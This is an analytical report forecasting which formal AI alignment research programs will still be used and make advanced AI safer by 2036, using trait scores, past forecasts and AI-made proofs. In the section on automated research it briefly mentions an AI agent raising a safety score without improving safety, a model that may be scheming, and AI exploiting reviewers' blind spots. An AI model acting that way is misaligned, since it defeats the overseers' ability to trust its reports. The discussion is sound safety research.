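A trait shared by past successes is evidence that a current program will succeed only if the trait is less common among failures. If eight out of ten successful theories had no known rivals, but eight out of ten failed theories had none either, the lack of rivals would be worthless as evidence. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the trait is among successes than among failures, would be 1, leaving the odds of success unchanged.

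Particle physics has relevant examples of failure. In 1974, Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed an elegant theory that united three of the four known forces. It implied that protons occasionally decay. Experimenters watched huge tanks of water for years, saw no decays, and by the mid-1980s had ruled out the simplest version. Many physicists also expected the Large Hadron Collider to find the extra particles that supersymmetry predicts, but it hasn't. Dawid can reply that these theories faced more serious rivals than string theory does, but then the comparison depends heavily on who chooses the similar theories and whether they already know how each one turned out. The physicist Carlo Rovelli objects that arguments like Dawid's are a fair guide to what to work on but shouldn't be called confirmation. A funder can accept this objection, since a funder only needs to decide what work to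 support.

The ten alignment formalisms scored earlier include failures, so they allow a rough test of the same logic. If we add up each formalism's three scores and predict that only those with a total of 3 or more will hold up, we are right about eight of the ten and wrong about quantilizers and safe interruptibility. However, the cutoff of 3 was chosen with knowledge of which formalisms held up.

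It is fairer to learn from the older cases and then predict the newer ones. Six of the formalisms date from 2013 to 2016. The only survivor among them, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, has a total of 3, while the five failures average 2.6 and two of them score higher than the survivor. These cases alone give almost no reason to think the traits predict survival. But among the four formalisms from 2018 onward, all three survivors have higher totals (4, 5 and 7) than the one failure, the power-seeking theorems (2).

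A rule that ignores the traits and predicts that all work from 2018 onward will hold up, and no earlier work will, is also right in eight cases out of ten. Later researchers may have written with deep learning in mind, which would have improved both their scores and their chances, or newer ideas may just have had less time to fall out of use. Ten cases are too few to distinguish these explanations from the claim that the traits themselves matter. The date rule also predicts that all five current programs will hold up, which is hard to believe.

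Dawid's form of argument is sound and answers Feyerabend in principle. But there is little evidence to support it in alignment, so it justifies only a modest adjustment to the odds that a program will succeed.

### What carries over to mathematical programs

The most useful lesson is probably that reviewers are better at spotting weak work than at ranking good work. This pattern appears in the NeurIPS follow-up, and the grant studies are consistent with it. For formal programs, it gives some reason to take seriously the gap between singular learning theory's total of 6 and natural latents' total of 2, but very little reason to care whether heuristic arguments, at 4, really belong above infra-Bayesianism, at 3.

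Averaging many independent forecasts should help too, but is hard to arrange for formal alignment programs. DellaVigna and Pope could ask 208 economists and psychologists to forecast the results of a typing task. Far fewer people can follow the proofs in infra-Bayesianism, and many of them work on it or have studied with those who do, so their errors are unlikely to cancel out. Outsiders can check some traits, like the p-value of a published finding, without relying on such a small group.

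The accuracy figures don't carry over to long research programs. Replication forecasters answer a clear question about a finished study and find out within months whether they were right. Someone who forecasts a ten-year program gets almost no feedback of that kind. The proposals in *TASTE* were for experiments, and the human-written ones that inspired them came from a four-month fellowship, so the study doesn't show how well the same experts would judge a theory of agents.

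Progress in mathematics is also uneven. Carl Ludwig Siegel recalled a lecture from around 1920 in which David Hilbert, a leading mathematician of his day, said that nobody in the room would live to see a proof that 2 to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The proof came about ten years later. This is only one anecdote, but it illustrates how a mathematical program can look stuck for years because it lacks a single idea, whereas steady laboratory work usually produces at least some publishable data.

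Forecasts about programs can also be self-fulfilling. Cortes and Lawrence could follow papers after NeurIPS rejected them, because their authors published them elsewhere. But a formal alignment program may have only one or two possible funders. If they turn it down because of a low score, its researchers find other jobs, the program counts as another low-scoring failure, and nobody learns whether it would have succeeded with funding.

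## Forecasts made about formal alignment work and how they turned out

Funders, outside researchers and program leaders have made forecasts about formal alignment work since at least 2016, though they rarely called them that. These forecasts appear in grant reports, research plans and job advertisements, and enough time has passed to check some of them.

### Open Philanthropy and MIRI

By September 2016, the largest grant the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had received was $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving (MIRI, 2016). MIRI was then the main center for agent foundations. Open Philanthropy published its reasons at length because it had found MIRI's work so hard to judge. It had asked for some of MIRI's best recent results and received five. Four technical advisers, including Christiano, and eight outside academics took part in the reviews. Daniel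 Dewey, an Open Philanthropy staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

The reviewers thought progress had been limited, comparing the five results to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to AI powerful enough to transform society within 20 years. That period ends in 2036, but the forecast looks right so far. Developers build the strongest systems with deep learning, and logical induction, the best known of the five results, has no reported use on a trained system.

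The reviews were less helpful for ranking the results. The paper that most impressed its outside reviewer, which included an application to model polymorphism, is now little known. An unpublished draft by Kosoy got very mixed reviews, but she later founded one of the five programs active now.

MIRI had itself predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. The prediction came true, but it didn't help the funder decide whether the work was good.

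A year later the funder gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the increase largely to a very positive review of logical induction by one outstanding machine learning researcher. The funder remained skeptical overall but was more confident that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. No outcome could contradict that forecast, because if the chance was 5%, the work would not be extremely valuable 19 times out of 20. MIRI has since moved most of its effort from research to policy and public communication.

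The three traits would have counted against the larger grant, at least as a way to produce something people use, since logical induction scores only 2 out of 9 on them. But they would have added little in 2016, because the funder already had similar concerns. It worried that MIRI had very little hands-on experience with machine learning, and suspected that safety research works best when "closely coupled" with it. This is useful evidence for the closeness trait because the funder wrote it before anyone knew what would become of logical induction.

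### Dewey's 10%

In 2017, Dewey assessed highly reliable agent design, MIRI's name for its attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way. He thought that if this work reached a high level of maturity while researchers did little other alignment work, there was about a 20% chance it would significantly help people build aligned AI. He lowered this to about 10% because other research might make the work unnecessary.

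He gave three main reasons. He knew of no case in which anyone had used such a complete description to fix or prevent a problem in an AI system. Few AI researchers, even among those he considered most thoughtful about alignment, strongly supported the work. He also thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He still considered 1% too low, because he respected the MIRI researchers who disagreed with him.

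Nobody can score Dewey's 10% forecast, because the theory never reached the maturity that the forecast assumed. His reasons are easier to check. He argued that if the theory was going to apply to advanced AI, some early results should already apply to current systems, and nine years later they still don't. Training on human feedback, which is close to the alternative he favored, became standard practice. He also hoped that this alternative could make people confident that a system was aligned, but Christiano, whose ideas he was drawing on, wrote in 2026 that current systems are not aligned with what people intend.

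Soares, who then led MIRI, replied to Dewey with his own forecast. He expected a good formal account of reasoning about unproved mathematics to be useful in roughly the way Bayesian ideas are useful in machine learning. This hasn't happened, but he set no deadline.

Dewey's reasons overlap with empirical contact and closeness to real training, so his record slightly supports judging programs by those traits. The support is weak because he and Open Philanthropy were judging the same family of theories, and someone who predicted that every formal theory would go unused would have done just as well.

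### Critch's ratings of ten research areas

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), the AI researcher Andrew Critch rated ten areas on how much they would help prevent AI from causing harm on the scale of human extinction. He also scored how neglected each area was at the time and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. Four of these areas are especially relevant here.

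| Area | Helpfulness (out of 10) | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimization | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 7 |

Critch mostly asked who would have a reason to pay for the work. Advertisers and technology companies already needed preference learning, which infers what people want from their choices. He thought companies would also need interpretability to develop products faster. Agent foundations had no such customers and had grown little in universities, and MIRI had produced about half of the field's progress.

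With four years left, he seems to be right about three of these areas. Preference learning has become central to training language models, interpretability is now very popular, and agent foundations is still tiny. His reason for expecting interpretability to grow has held up less well, because companies have kept releasing more capable models without understanding how they work. Side-effect minimization is harder to judge. It includes attainable utility preservation, which held up, so a formalism can survive in an area that remains fairly neglected.

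The helpfulness ratings are nearly impossible to score, because people who agree on everything that has happened since could still disagree about how helpful the work was. Critch gave preference learning 1 out of 10 because he thought it would mainly help companies release AI products sooner. Christiano objected in a comment on Critch's post that developers who can better control what an AI is trying to do are less likely to build one that does what nobody wants.

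Judging by the three traits would also have placed preference learning and interpretability above agent foundations, so it would not have improved on Critch's forecast. But Critch also asked who will pay for the work, which the traits don't cover. Funding may explain part of the traits' apparent success, because companies have more reason to fund methods that fit the way they already train models.

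### Surveys of researchers

Surveys don't depend on one person's judgment. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reported the views of about 125 alignment researchers. The respondents were most excited about interpretability and about evaluations, which test what models can do, and least excited about theoretical work, including provably safe systems. These preferences match the traits of past survivors fairly well.

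The match may only mean that researchers prefer work with visible results and that the traits also select for such work. Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability are popular because progress in them is tangible, measurable and prestigious. Their company, which pursues neglected approaches, has an interest in this explanation. The respondents also doubted that the field was on track to solve alignment, so they were not predicting that their favorite work would be enough.

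*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed survey, in which 53 of 515 invited experts rated research areas they knew. They scored each area from 1 to 5 on whether solving its main problems would significantly reduce severe harm, and on whether $10 million over two years would produce measurable progress. An area's "promise" score is the product of its two averages, up to a maximum of 25. Seventy-six areas received enough ratings to be ranked, and several are close to formalisms with trait scores.

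| Area | Rank | Promise | Closest formalism and its total trait score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 32 | 14.4 | Debate: 5 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 39 | 13.8 | Heuristic arguments: 4 |
| Developmental interpretability | 50 | 12.3 | Singular learning theory: 6 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 11.8 | Guaranteed safe AI, 2024 version: 4 |
| Embedded agency | 59 | 11.0 | Infra-Bayesianism: 3 |
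| Causal incentives | 71 | 8.4 | Causal influence diagrams: 4 |
| Loss landscape analysis | 76 | 4.7 | Singular learning theory: 6 |

The first five rows roughly follow the trait scores, apart from singular learning theory. But the experts ranked causal incentives below embedded agency, even though causal influence diagrams held up and embedded agency has a much weaker record of use. They also disagreed strongly with one another about causal incentives.

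Singular learning theory appears twice because it fits two of the survey's areas, one ranked 50th and the other last. A program's rank clearly depends a lot on its label, although only three people rated loss landscape analysis and that area includes much other work. Each area in the table had between 3 and 11 raters. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that a two-year horizon puts slower research at a disadvantage.

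### What program leaders expected

Program leaders know their own work best, but they also need to attract money and staff. In December 2021, Wentworth gave the first version of his plan a better than even chance of working in time. That version aimed for an AI that would learn human values. By 2023, *The Plan* had dropped that aim and instead sought a good target among an AI's internal concepts.

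At the end of 2024, Wentworth wrote that natural latents had basically solved his biggest mathematical problem, which was handling approximation. The next task was to connect theory with practice, which would ultimately mean building a product and learning from its users. A year later, *The Plan* describes a search for another piece of theory, and Wentworth says he doesn't yet know what it will look like. The open problems include how to represent high-level information and how to find the laws that relate high-level variables.

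Wentworth also estimated in 2024 that he and Lorell needed to become three to four times as productive to be roughly on track. One reader of the 2025 update objected that their progress didn't match how close they believed they were. Revising a plan after learning something is sensible, but each revision makes the original forecast harder to check.

Timaeus made more specific predictions. It was initially unsure whether it could scale up estimates of the learning coefficient and whether structure in networks forms in sudden transitions. Four months later, it reported much less doubt about both. It had found hidden transitions in small transformers, but they were not necessarily fast when measured in training steps, so it began calling them "developmental stages". The evidence justified the new name but also showed that the original idea was partly wrong.

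In early 2024, Timaeus aimed to analyze GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by the end of the year. It seems to have beaten this target, at least in model size. In early 2025, Timaeus reported that its methods worked on models with billions of parameters, "eliminating our main concerns around tractability". The claim about tractability was too strong, since Ji and colleagues later got mostly impossible estimates from a standard version of the method on Pythia-1B, though Timaeus had developed better samplers by then.

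The targets for 2025 were harder. A paper on susceptibilities appeared that year, as planned. Timaeus also expected to reach tens of billions of parameters and hoped to demonstrate safety improvements for frontier models within 6 to 12 months. The largest applications that Ji and colleagues listed in 2026 were still below 10 billion parameters, and no frontier developer has reported relying on the method. Unless some work is unpublished, Timaeus missed the latter two targets.

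Christiano's August 2026 estimate of about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals is the most carefully stated forecast. Success would require automatic, efficient methods for explaining trained models, including models trained on real-world data. The explanations would have to answer questions about rare behavior that sampling can't. His estimate is more optimistic than Dewey's 10%, because Dewey assumed that the theory would mature and Christiano's figure includes the chance that it won't.

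### Why so few forecasts can be scored

MIRI's prediction about its reviewers and Timaeus's targets for 2024 and 2025 are the only forecasts here that have come due with reasonably clear results. Timaeus met its easier targets and apparently missed the harder ones. This suggests it was somewhat optimistic, but one group's targets can't show how optimistic program leaders are in general. Groups that set no dates avoid visible misses, so Timaeus's misses are not fair evidence that it forecasts worse than they do.

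Many of the other forecasts are too vague to be proven wrong. Timaeus expected to have "some idea" by mid-2024 of whether it could automate the discovery of circuits, which would be true after almost any result. ARIA did better by stating a hypothesis about access to dangerous AI and later saying that events had falsified it.

People also tend to remember the forecasts that came true. In 2020, Critch recalled that he had concluded in 2011 that deep learning would take off and create a need for alignment work. In 2026, Christiano pointed to his own 2016 post about how a large neural network trained by reinforcement learning might reach human-level ability. Readers can check Christiano's post, but Critch's account depends on his memory. Even a good forecast about AI is limited evidence of skill at judging formal programs. Christiano, for example, tended to be the most optimistic of Open Philanthropy's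 advisers about MIRI's work, which has found few users.

The next important test should come between February and August 2027, by which time Christiano thinks ARC may well know if its approach has failed. He did not specify what would count as failure, but the closest thing to a criterion is the ARC overview's warning about good toy examples of the structure that training creates. If ARC still has no such examples by August 2027, the 10% estimate should be lowered.

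## Machine-made proofs and short deadlines

Some of the ten past formalisms found users and others didn't, but all were tested when proofs were scarce and researchers seemed to have decades. By late 2026, AI could prove major theorems, and some leaders of formal programs thought superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might be a few years away. Under these conditions, the traits of past survivors may be a worse guide to the prospects of current programs.

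### What AI can now prove

The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open for more than 160 years when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026 that he had made with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted the proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but it may take them years to understand why.

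A month earlier, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two hypotheses that computer scientists had long used as evidence that other problems are hard. The first concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook algorithm takes about n² steps, and the hypothesis was that no algorithm could lower the exponent. The new algorithm takes about n^1.9992 steps, which saves only about 1% for a million numbers, ignoring constant factors. The second hypothesis concerns finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, where the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995.

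Claude found the algorithm without human input while working on an Anthropic employee's request to check and improve some cryptographic constructions. The algorithm modifies a 1982 method for multiplying matrices. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had tried similar approaches without success, simplified and extended Claude's result. Claude later checked the main theorems in Lean.

Formal alignment programs have already benefited from AI proofs. GPT-6 Astra improved Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound, and language models helped Lorell prove a conjecture about natural latents. In both cases people had already stated the question precisely. The answers strengthened the theories but didn't bring them any closer to applying to a trained network.

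### What is still scarce

People could check the Riemann proof so quickly partly because experts had already vetted a formal statement of the hypothesis. Formal alignment programs often have no such statement. ARC has not defined "mechanistic", and nobody has turned its idea for detecting anomalies into a conjecture. Even an AI that could prove any true conjecture in a day wouldn't solve these problems, because it doesn't yet have a formal statement to prove.

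Finding the right definitions can also be most of the work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) says that a theorem that may be his second best takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right. Resolution likewise suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

One person's experience suggests how much this limits the gain from faster proofs. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) reports that AI often does in minutes what would otherwise take hours, but estimates that it raises overall productivity by only about 50%. Eliminating a third of the work and leaving the rest unchanged would produce the same gain. The remaining work includes thinking of theorems worth proving and reorganizing the results to make them clear.

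Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that mathematicians used to judge a result's importance mostly by whether it helped solve a notoriously hard problem. When proofs are easy to produce, they have to decide more openly which questions matter. Alignment theorists have always had to do this, because the difficulty of a theorem about an ideal agent was never evidence that real systems resemble that agent.

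AI may get better at these tasks too, so choosing definitions may not remain a human job for long. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that October's proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis combined known ideas and needed no new concepts. But the Lean and Mathlib communities refer to new ideas in the full proof, which mathematicians have yet to explain. And Claude's 3SUM algorithm was more important than the task Claude had been given, although people had already worked out why such an algorithm would matter.

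### The case that theory gains most

Resolution's founders, who came from UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, are betting that automation will help theory more than it helps purely experimental work. Of Resolution's $160 million grant, $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The funder confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. The founders want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, working on several theories at once.

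The argument starts from the difficulty of telling real progress from apparent progress when AI does much of the research. An agent told to raise a safety score might do so without making the model any safer. Theory gives researchers a second check, because they can see whether an idea holds up when they try to prove it, as well as when they test it by experiment.

Suppose 5% of an AI's ideas are sound, and an experiment passes 90% of the sound ideas and 20% of the unsound ones. About 19% of the ideas that pass will be sound. Adding a second filter, an attempted proof that is equally accurate and whose errors are independent of the experiment's, raises that share to about 52%. With better filters, people could safely let AI do more of the work unsupervised.

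The founders say that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and that even a rough proof is worth hundreds. This can be true within a mathematical model, where a proof covers more cases than any series of experiments could test. But a proof doesn't protect against a false assumption about the real system. Resolution partly concedes this by describing its future theories as toy ones, whose proofs will always leave room for further experimental tests.

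### Errors of judgment and useless theorems

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) divides research tasks into crisp ones, where experts can reliably agree on the right answer, and fuzzy ones, where they may not. Proving a theorem is a crisp task. Fuzzy tasks include judging how much a test on a small model shows about a superintelligent one and deciding which lines of research deserve more effort. Human judgment is systematically wrong on some fuzzy tasks. On those tasks, an AI trained on human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice.

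Even correct results can mislead when people combine them. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that a new model is scheming, and ten papers each provide evidence that halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption and together provide only as much evidence as one paper, the chance is still 33%. This also weakens the argument for two filters, because a proof and an experiment can share an assumption.

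In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers may not get that chance, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Two of the paper's four authors, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, also helped found Resolution, which says it is not confident that automation will work in time. The two positions are closer than they first appear. On both views, machines can do crisp work, and the open question is how much of alignment research can be made crisp.

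Machine-made proofs also make it easy to produce theory that is correct but useless. Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, invents the "Goedecke set", which contains every natural number whose digits add up to a prime, and asks who cares. A machine could prove hundreds of theorems about this set. It could just as easily define a new kind of ideal agent, prove fifty theorems about it, and write a persuasive introduction on why they matter for safety. Automated reviewers are not yet a reliable defense against such work, because even the best model in *TASTE* often disagreed with the experts.

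Mathematicians have similar worries about their own field. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. They argue that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers could harm the growth of new ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies that what counts as understanding has always changed, and that interpreting what AI produces may take many mathematicians working together. This is a reasonable answer for pure mathematics, which can wait for the interpretation.

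Resolution's argument is strongest for a program whose definitions already apply to real networks, because people can then test the consequences of each new theorem. Without that connection, a program could prove theorems a hundred times faster and still have no users.

### How a deadline changes the odds

A program that needs ten more years is of little use if superintelligence arrives in five. The table below gives the chance that a program finishes before superintelligence arrives, for two yearly chances of arrival chosen only for illustration.

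| Years of work left | 20% chance of arrival each year | 5% chance of arrival each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 90% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% |

Faster proofs help the slowest programs most in relative terms, but those programs remain at a disadvantage. If AI eliminated a third of the work in the ten-year program, the program's chance in the faster scenario would rise from 11% to about 23%.

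A short deadline does less harm to a research program that produces useful results before it is finished. Guaranteed safe AI in its 2026 form is in the best position, because each verified piece of software protects its users immediately, and general-purpose AI now writes the proofs. Singular learning theory also does fairly well, since researchers have already used it to correct a reward model. Heuristic arguments are harder to judge, because ARC may learn within a year whether its approach has failed, but an estimator is of little practical use until it works on trained networks.

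Short deadlines hurt natural latents and infra-Bayesianism most. Wentworth was still looking for the next piece of theory at the end of 2025, and Kosoy's plan explicitly depends on other people slowing AI development. An unfinished theory might still help if AI researchers could complete it, which would favor programs that have good definitions and mainly need proofs. But people would still have to judge whether the completed theory applied to the system they were about to build, a kind of judgment that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

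Some theorists accept that their work would help more if AI progressed slowly. Resolution has hired an agent foundations team whose projects concern concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory. The team includes Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, who work on condensation. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, team member Gillen writes that this work, like most AI safety work in his opinion, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon. He generally gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race toward it. He is also unsure how much AI will speed up the team's research.

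Funding such work can be reasonable even when a slowdown is unlikely. Suppose there is a 30% chance that development slows enough to match the 5% column, and a 70% chance that it matches the 20% column. The ten-year program then has about a 26% chance of finishing in time, and about 70% of that chance comes from the slower scenario, compared with about 38% for the two-year program. The case for funding foundational research therefore depends partly on the chance of a slowdown, and a funder who considers one nearly impossible has much less reason to pay for it.

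### What happens to the three traits

The newest of the ten formalisms dates from 2021, so no past case shows how the traits work under these conditions. Any change in the traits' weights has to be justified by argument.

Empirical contact should count for more. When theorems were hard to produce, a long list of them at least showed that capable people thought a theory was worth months of effort. Such a list is now much weaker evidence of that, and a test on a trained network can reveal a false assumption that no number of theorems would expose. But small experiments are also becoming easier, because AI agents can write and run the code. More of the programs that eventually fail will have a toy demonstration, so a score of 1 will mean less. The extra weight should go to scores of 2 and 3, which require predictions that could have failed.

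Machine-made proofs make modest scope less important, because if AI can finish large theories quickly, there is less need for each part to be useful alone. Resolution also aims to combine partial results from different programs, for example by using learning theory to find out whether training can reach the safe outcomes that a theory of debate predicts. Short deadlines make modest scope more important, because the whole theory may never be finished. The deadline seems to matter more for now, since the largest programs are held up mainly by missing definitions and unproved links to real systems. Modest scope should therefore keep its full weight unless AI development slows.

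Closeness to real training should count for slightly more. AI can help translate a theorem about ideal agents into a claim about neural networks, but someone still has to judge which assumptions carry over, and a short deadline leaves less time to do that. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, developers will also probably train it with methods fairly similar to today's. Over a longer period those methods could change a lot, and a theory designed around gradient descent might become outdated.

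## Turning the scores into a forecast

The table below collects the five programs' scores. Guaranteed safe AI appears twice because ARIA changed its version of the program so much. The last column gives one score in each row that a fair reader could raise or lower by a point.

| Program | Empirical contact | Modest scope | Closeness | Total | Most debatable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Closeness: 3 for the experiments, 1 for the theorems |
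| Guaranteed safe AI, 2026 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | Closeness: 1 if research on neural certificates counts for more |
| Guaranteed safe AI, 2024 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Scope: 0, because the safety case needed every part |
| Heuristic arguments | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Contact: 2 if the early transformer tests count |
| Infra-Bayesianism | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Contact: 0 if the three years start in 2020 |
| Natural latents | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Contact: 0, because no learned system has faced a test |

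Readers could also disagree about singular learning theory's score for contact. They might give it a 3 if they count the work of Ji and colleagues as an outside replication, or a 1 if they regard the parentheses and gridworld networks as toy examples.

### From counts to a chance

The calculation needs a trait that a formalism either has or lacks, such as a score of at least 1 for empirical contact. All four past formalisms that held up have this trait, and so do two of the six that didn't hold up.

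1. Start from the base rate. Four of the ten held up, so the odds are 4 to 6, or 0.67.
2. Find the likelihood ratio. The trait appears in 100% of the survivors and 33% of the others, a raw ratio of 3. But four cases can't show that every survivor has it. Add-one smoothing corrects for this by adding two imaginary cases to each group, one with the trait and one without. The shares become 5/6 and 3/8, and the ratio falls to 2.2.
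3. Multiply. The new odds are 0.67 × 2.2, or about 1.5, which is a 60% chance.
4. Check how easily luck could produce the pattern. There are 210 ways to pick six formalisms from ten, and 15 of them include all four survivors. If the trait had nothing to do with survival, a pattern this strong would therefore occur about 7% of the time (p = 0.07).

The same method gives a formalism without the trait a 15% chance. Scoring natural latents or infra-Bayesianism 0 instead of 1 for contact would therefore lower its chance from 60% to 15%, although reasonable people could choose either score.

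The scores of past formalisms matter just as much. Two of the four survivors and one of the six others have a 3 for scope, which gives a program with that score a 57% chance of survival, with a p-value of 0.33. Debate, another survivor, has a 2, but someone could argue that it deserves a 3 because it is a procedure useful by itself. Three of the four survivors would then have a 3. The raw ratio would be 4.5 and the smoothed ratio about 2.7, so the chance of survival would rise to 64% and the p-value would fall to 0.12.

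Multiplying the ratios for several traits counts the same evidence more than once. Two survivors, debate and attainable utility preservation, score 2 for closeness, and none of the failures do, which gives a smoothed ratio of 4 and a chance of 73%. Multiplying by the ratio for contact as well raises the chance to 86%. But both of those formalisms also score at least 1 for contact, so requiring both traits picks out the same two cases, and the chance should stay at 73%. Including the ratio for a scope of 3 would raise the chance to 92%, even though only one past formalism has all three traits.

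### Other explanations for survival

Features that have nothing to do with a formalism's content predict survival about as well as the traits do.

| Feature | Held up | Did not | Chance if present | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact of at least 1 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 60% | 0.07 |
| Came from somewhere other than MIRI | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 60% | 0.07 |
| Closeness of at least 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 73% | 0.13 |
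| Published in 2018 or later | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 64% | 0.12 |
| Scope of 3 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 57% | 0.33 |
| Led by staff of OpenAI or Google DeepMind | 2 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 57% | 0.33 |

MIRI produced tiling agents, utility indifference, logical induction and quantilizers, none of which survived. They may have failed because they had little contact with experiments. MIRI also had few machine learning engineers and few ties to companies that could have used its work, and either of these shortages could explain both the low scores and the lack of users.

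A large company can pay for experiments, which raises the score for contact, and its staff are potential users. Later publication could also have raised both the scores and the chances of survival.

Money could affect the current programs too. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the £27 million that UK AISI and its partners had available for alignment research. The Timaeus researchers who lead work on singular learning theory are now part of Resolution. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant will pay for computing as well as staff. The grant should lead to more experiments and more users, even if the theory is no better than its rivals.

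This confounding does limited harm to a pure forecast. If contact predicts survival only because well-funded groups run experiments, it still predicts survival. The confounding becomes a problem when people act on the scores, because a program that adds a toy experiment to raise its score doesn't gain the sponsor or the users that may have helped past programs survive.

### Famous cases and the base rate

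A 40% base rate is probably too high, because a list of well-known formalisms leaves out most of the failures. UK AISI's first funding round alone drew applications from 466 institutions, and few of those projects are likely to produce a formalism that is well known in 2036.

If there were really 40 comparable formalisms and only the same four held up, the base rate would be 10%. If the forgotten failures had toy demonstrations as often as the famous failures did, the likelihood ratio would still be 2.2, but the chance that a program with some contact holds up would fall from 60% to 20%.

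The best base rate for the current programs is probably between 10% and 40%. They have already attracted attention and money, which most ideas never do, but nobody selected them for having lasted.

### A range for each program

The forecast covers two outcomes. A program is "still used" if, at the end of 2036, it meets the standard for holding up. A program whose methods AI has made obsolete by then doesn't count. A program "makes advanced AI safer" if a developer of the most capable systems relies on it to prevent or detect serious failures, and outside evidence indicates that it works.

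The starting ranges use closeness alone, because every current program scores at least 1 for contact and closeness separates them best. The low end of each range assumes a base rate of 10%, and the high end assumes 40%. The other two columns are judgments that adjust for what the calculation leaves out.

| Program | Starting range | Still used | Makes advanced AI safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | 31–73% | 40–70% | 5–15% |
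| Heuristic arguments | 31–73% | 20–45% | 3–10% |
| Natural latents | 6–28% | 5–25% | 1–5% |
| Infra-Bayesianism | 6–28% | 10–30% | 1–5% |
| Guaranteed safe AI, 2024 | 31–73% | 10–30% | 1–5% |
| Guaranteed safe AI, 2026 | 6–28% | 50–80% | 5–20% |

Singular learning theory keeps most of its starting range because outsiders have begun to pick it up. Ji and colleagues tested it on a language model, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, explains the local learning coefficient step by step. Being covered in a survey helps people find a method, though it doesn't count as use.

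Heuristic arguments have the same closeness score but a lower range, because an estimator for random networks has few uses. Natural latents stay close to their starting range. Levine calls them "a first answer" to the question of translating concepts. That may attract mathematicians, but it doesn't provide a tool.

Infra-Bayesianism gets a slightly higher forecast because it is related to work in academic learning theory. Kosoy and Pathak point out that smoothed online learning, an established model, is a special case of their kind of adversary, although the learner in that model knows the credal set in advance and must meet a stricter regret standard. Learning theorists could use the infra-Bayesian theorems even if they had no interest in alignment.

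The starting range is least informative for guaranteed safe AI, because the 2024 version has lost its main sponsor and the 2026 version's low score for closeness does not hinder its use. The range for the 2026 version covers only uses that count for AI safety.

The safety ranges are much lower because several more things have to go right. If there is a 55% chance that singular learning theory is still used, a 50% chance that a frontier developer then relies on it, and a one-in-three chance that it then helps with a serious failure, the chance of all three is about 9%. For heuristic arguments, the top of the range matches the odds Christiano himself gave of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals. For guaranteed safe AI, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current methods could not give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. The program's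 2026 version can still help by verifying the software around an AI system. Even Resolution, which is betting on several such programs, says it knows of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed.

### Milestones for the end of 2027

| Program | Raise the estimate if | Lower it if |
|---|---|---|
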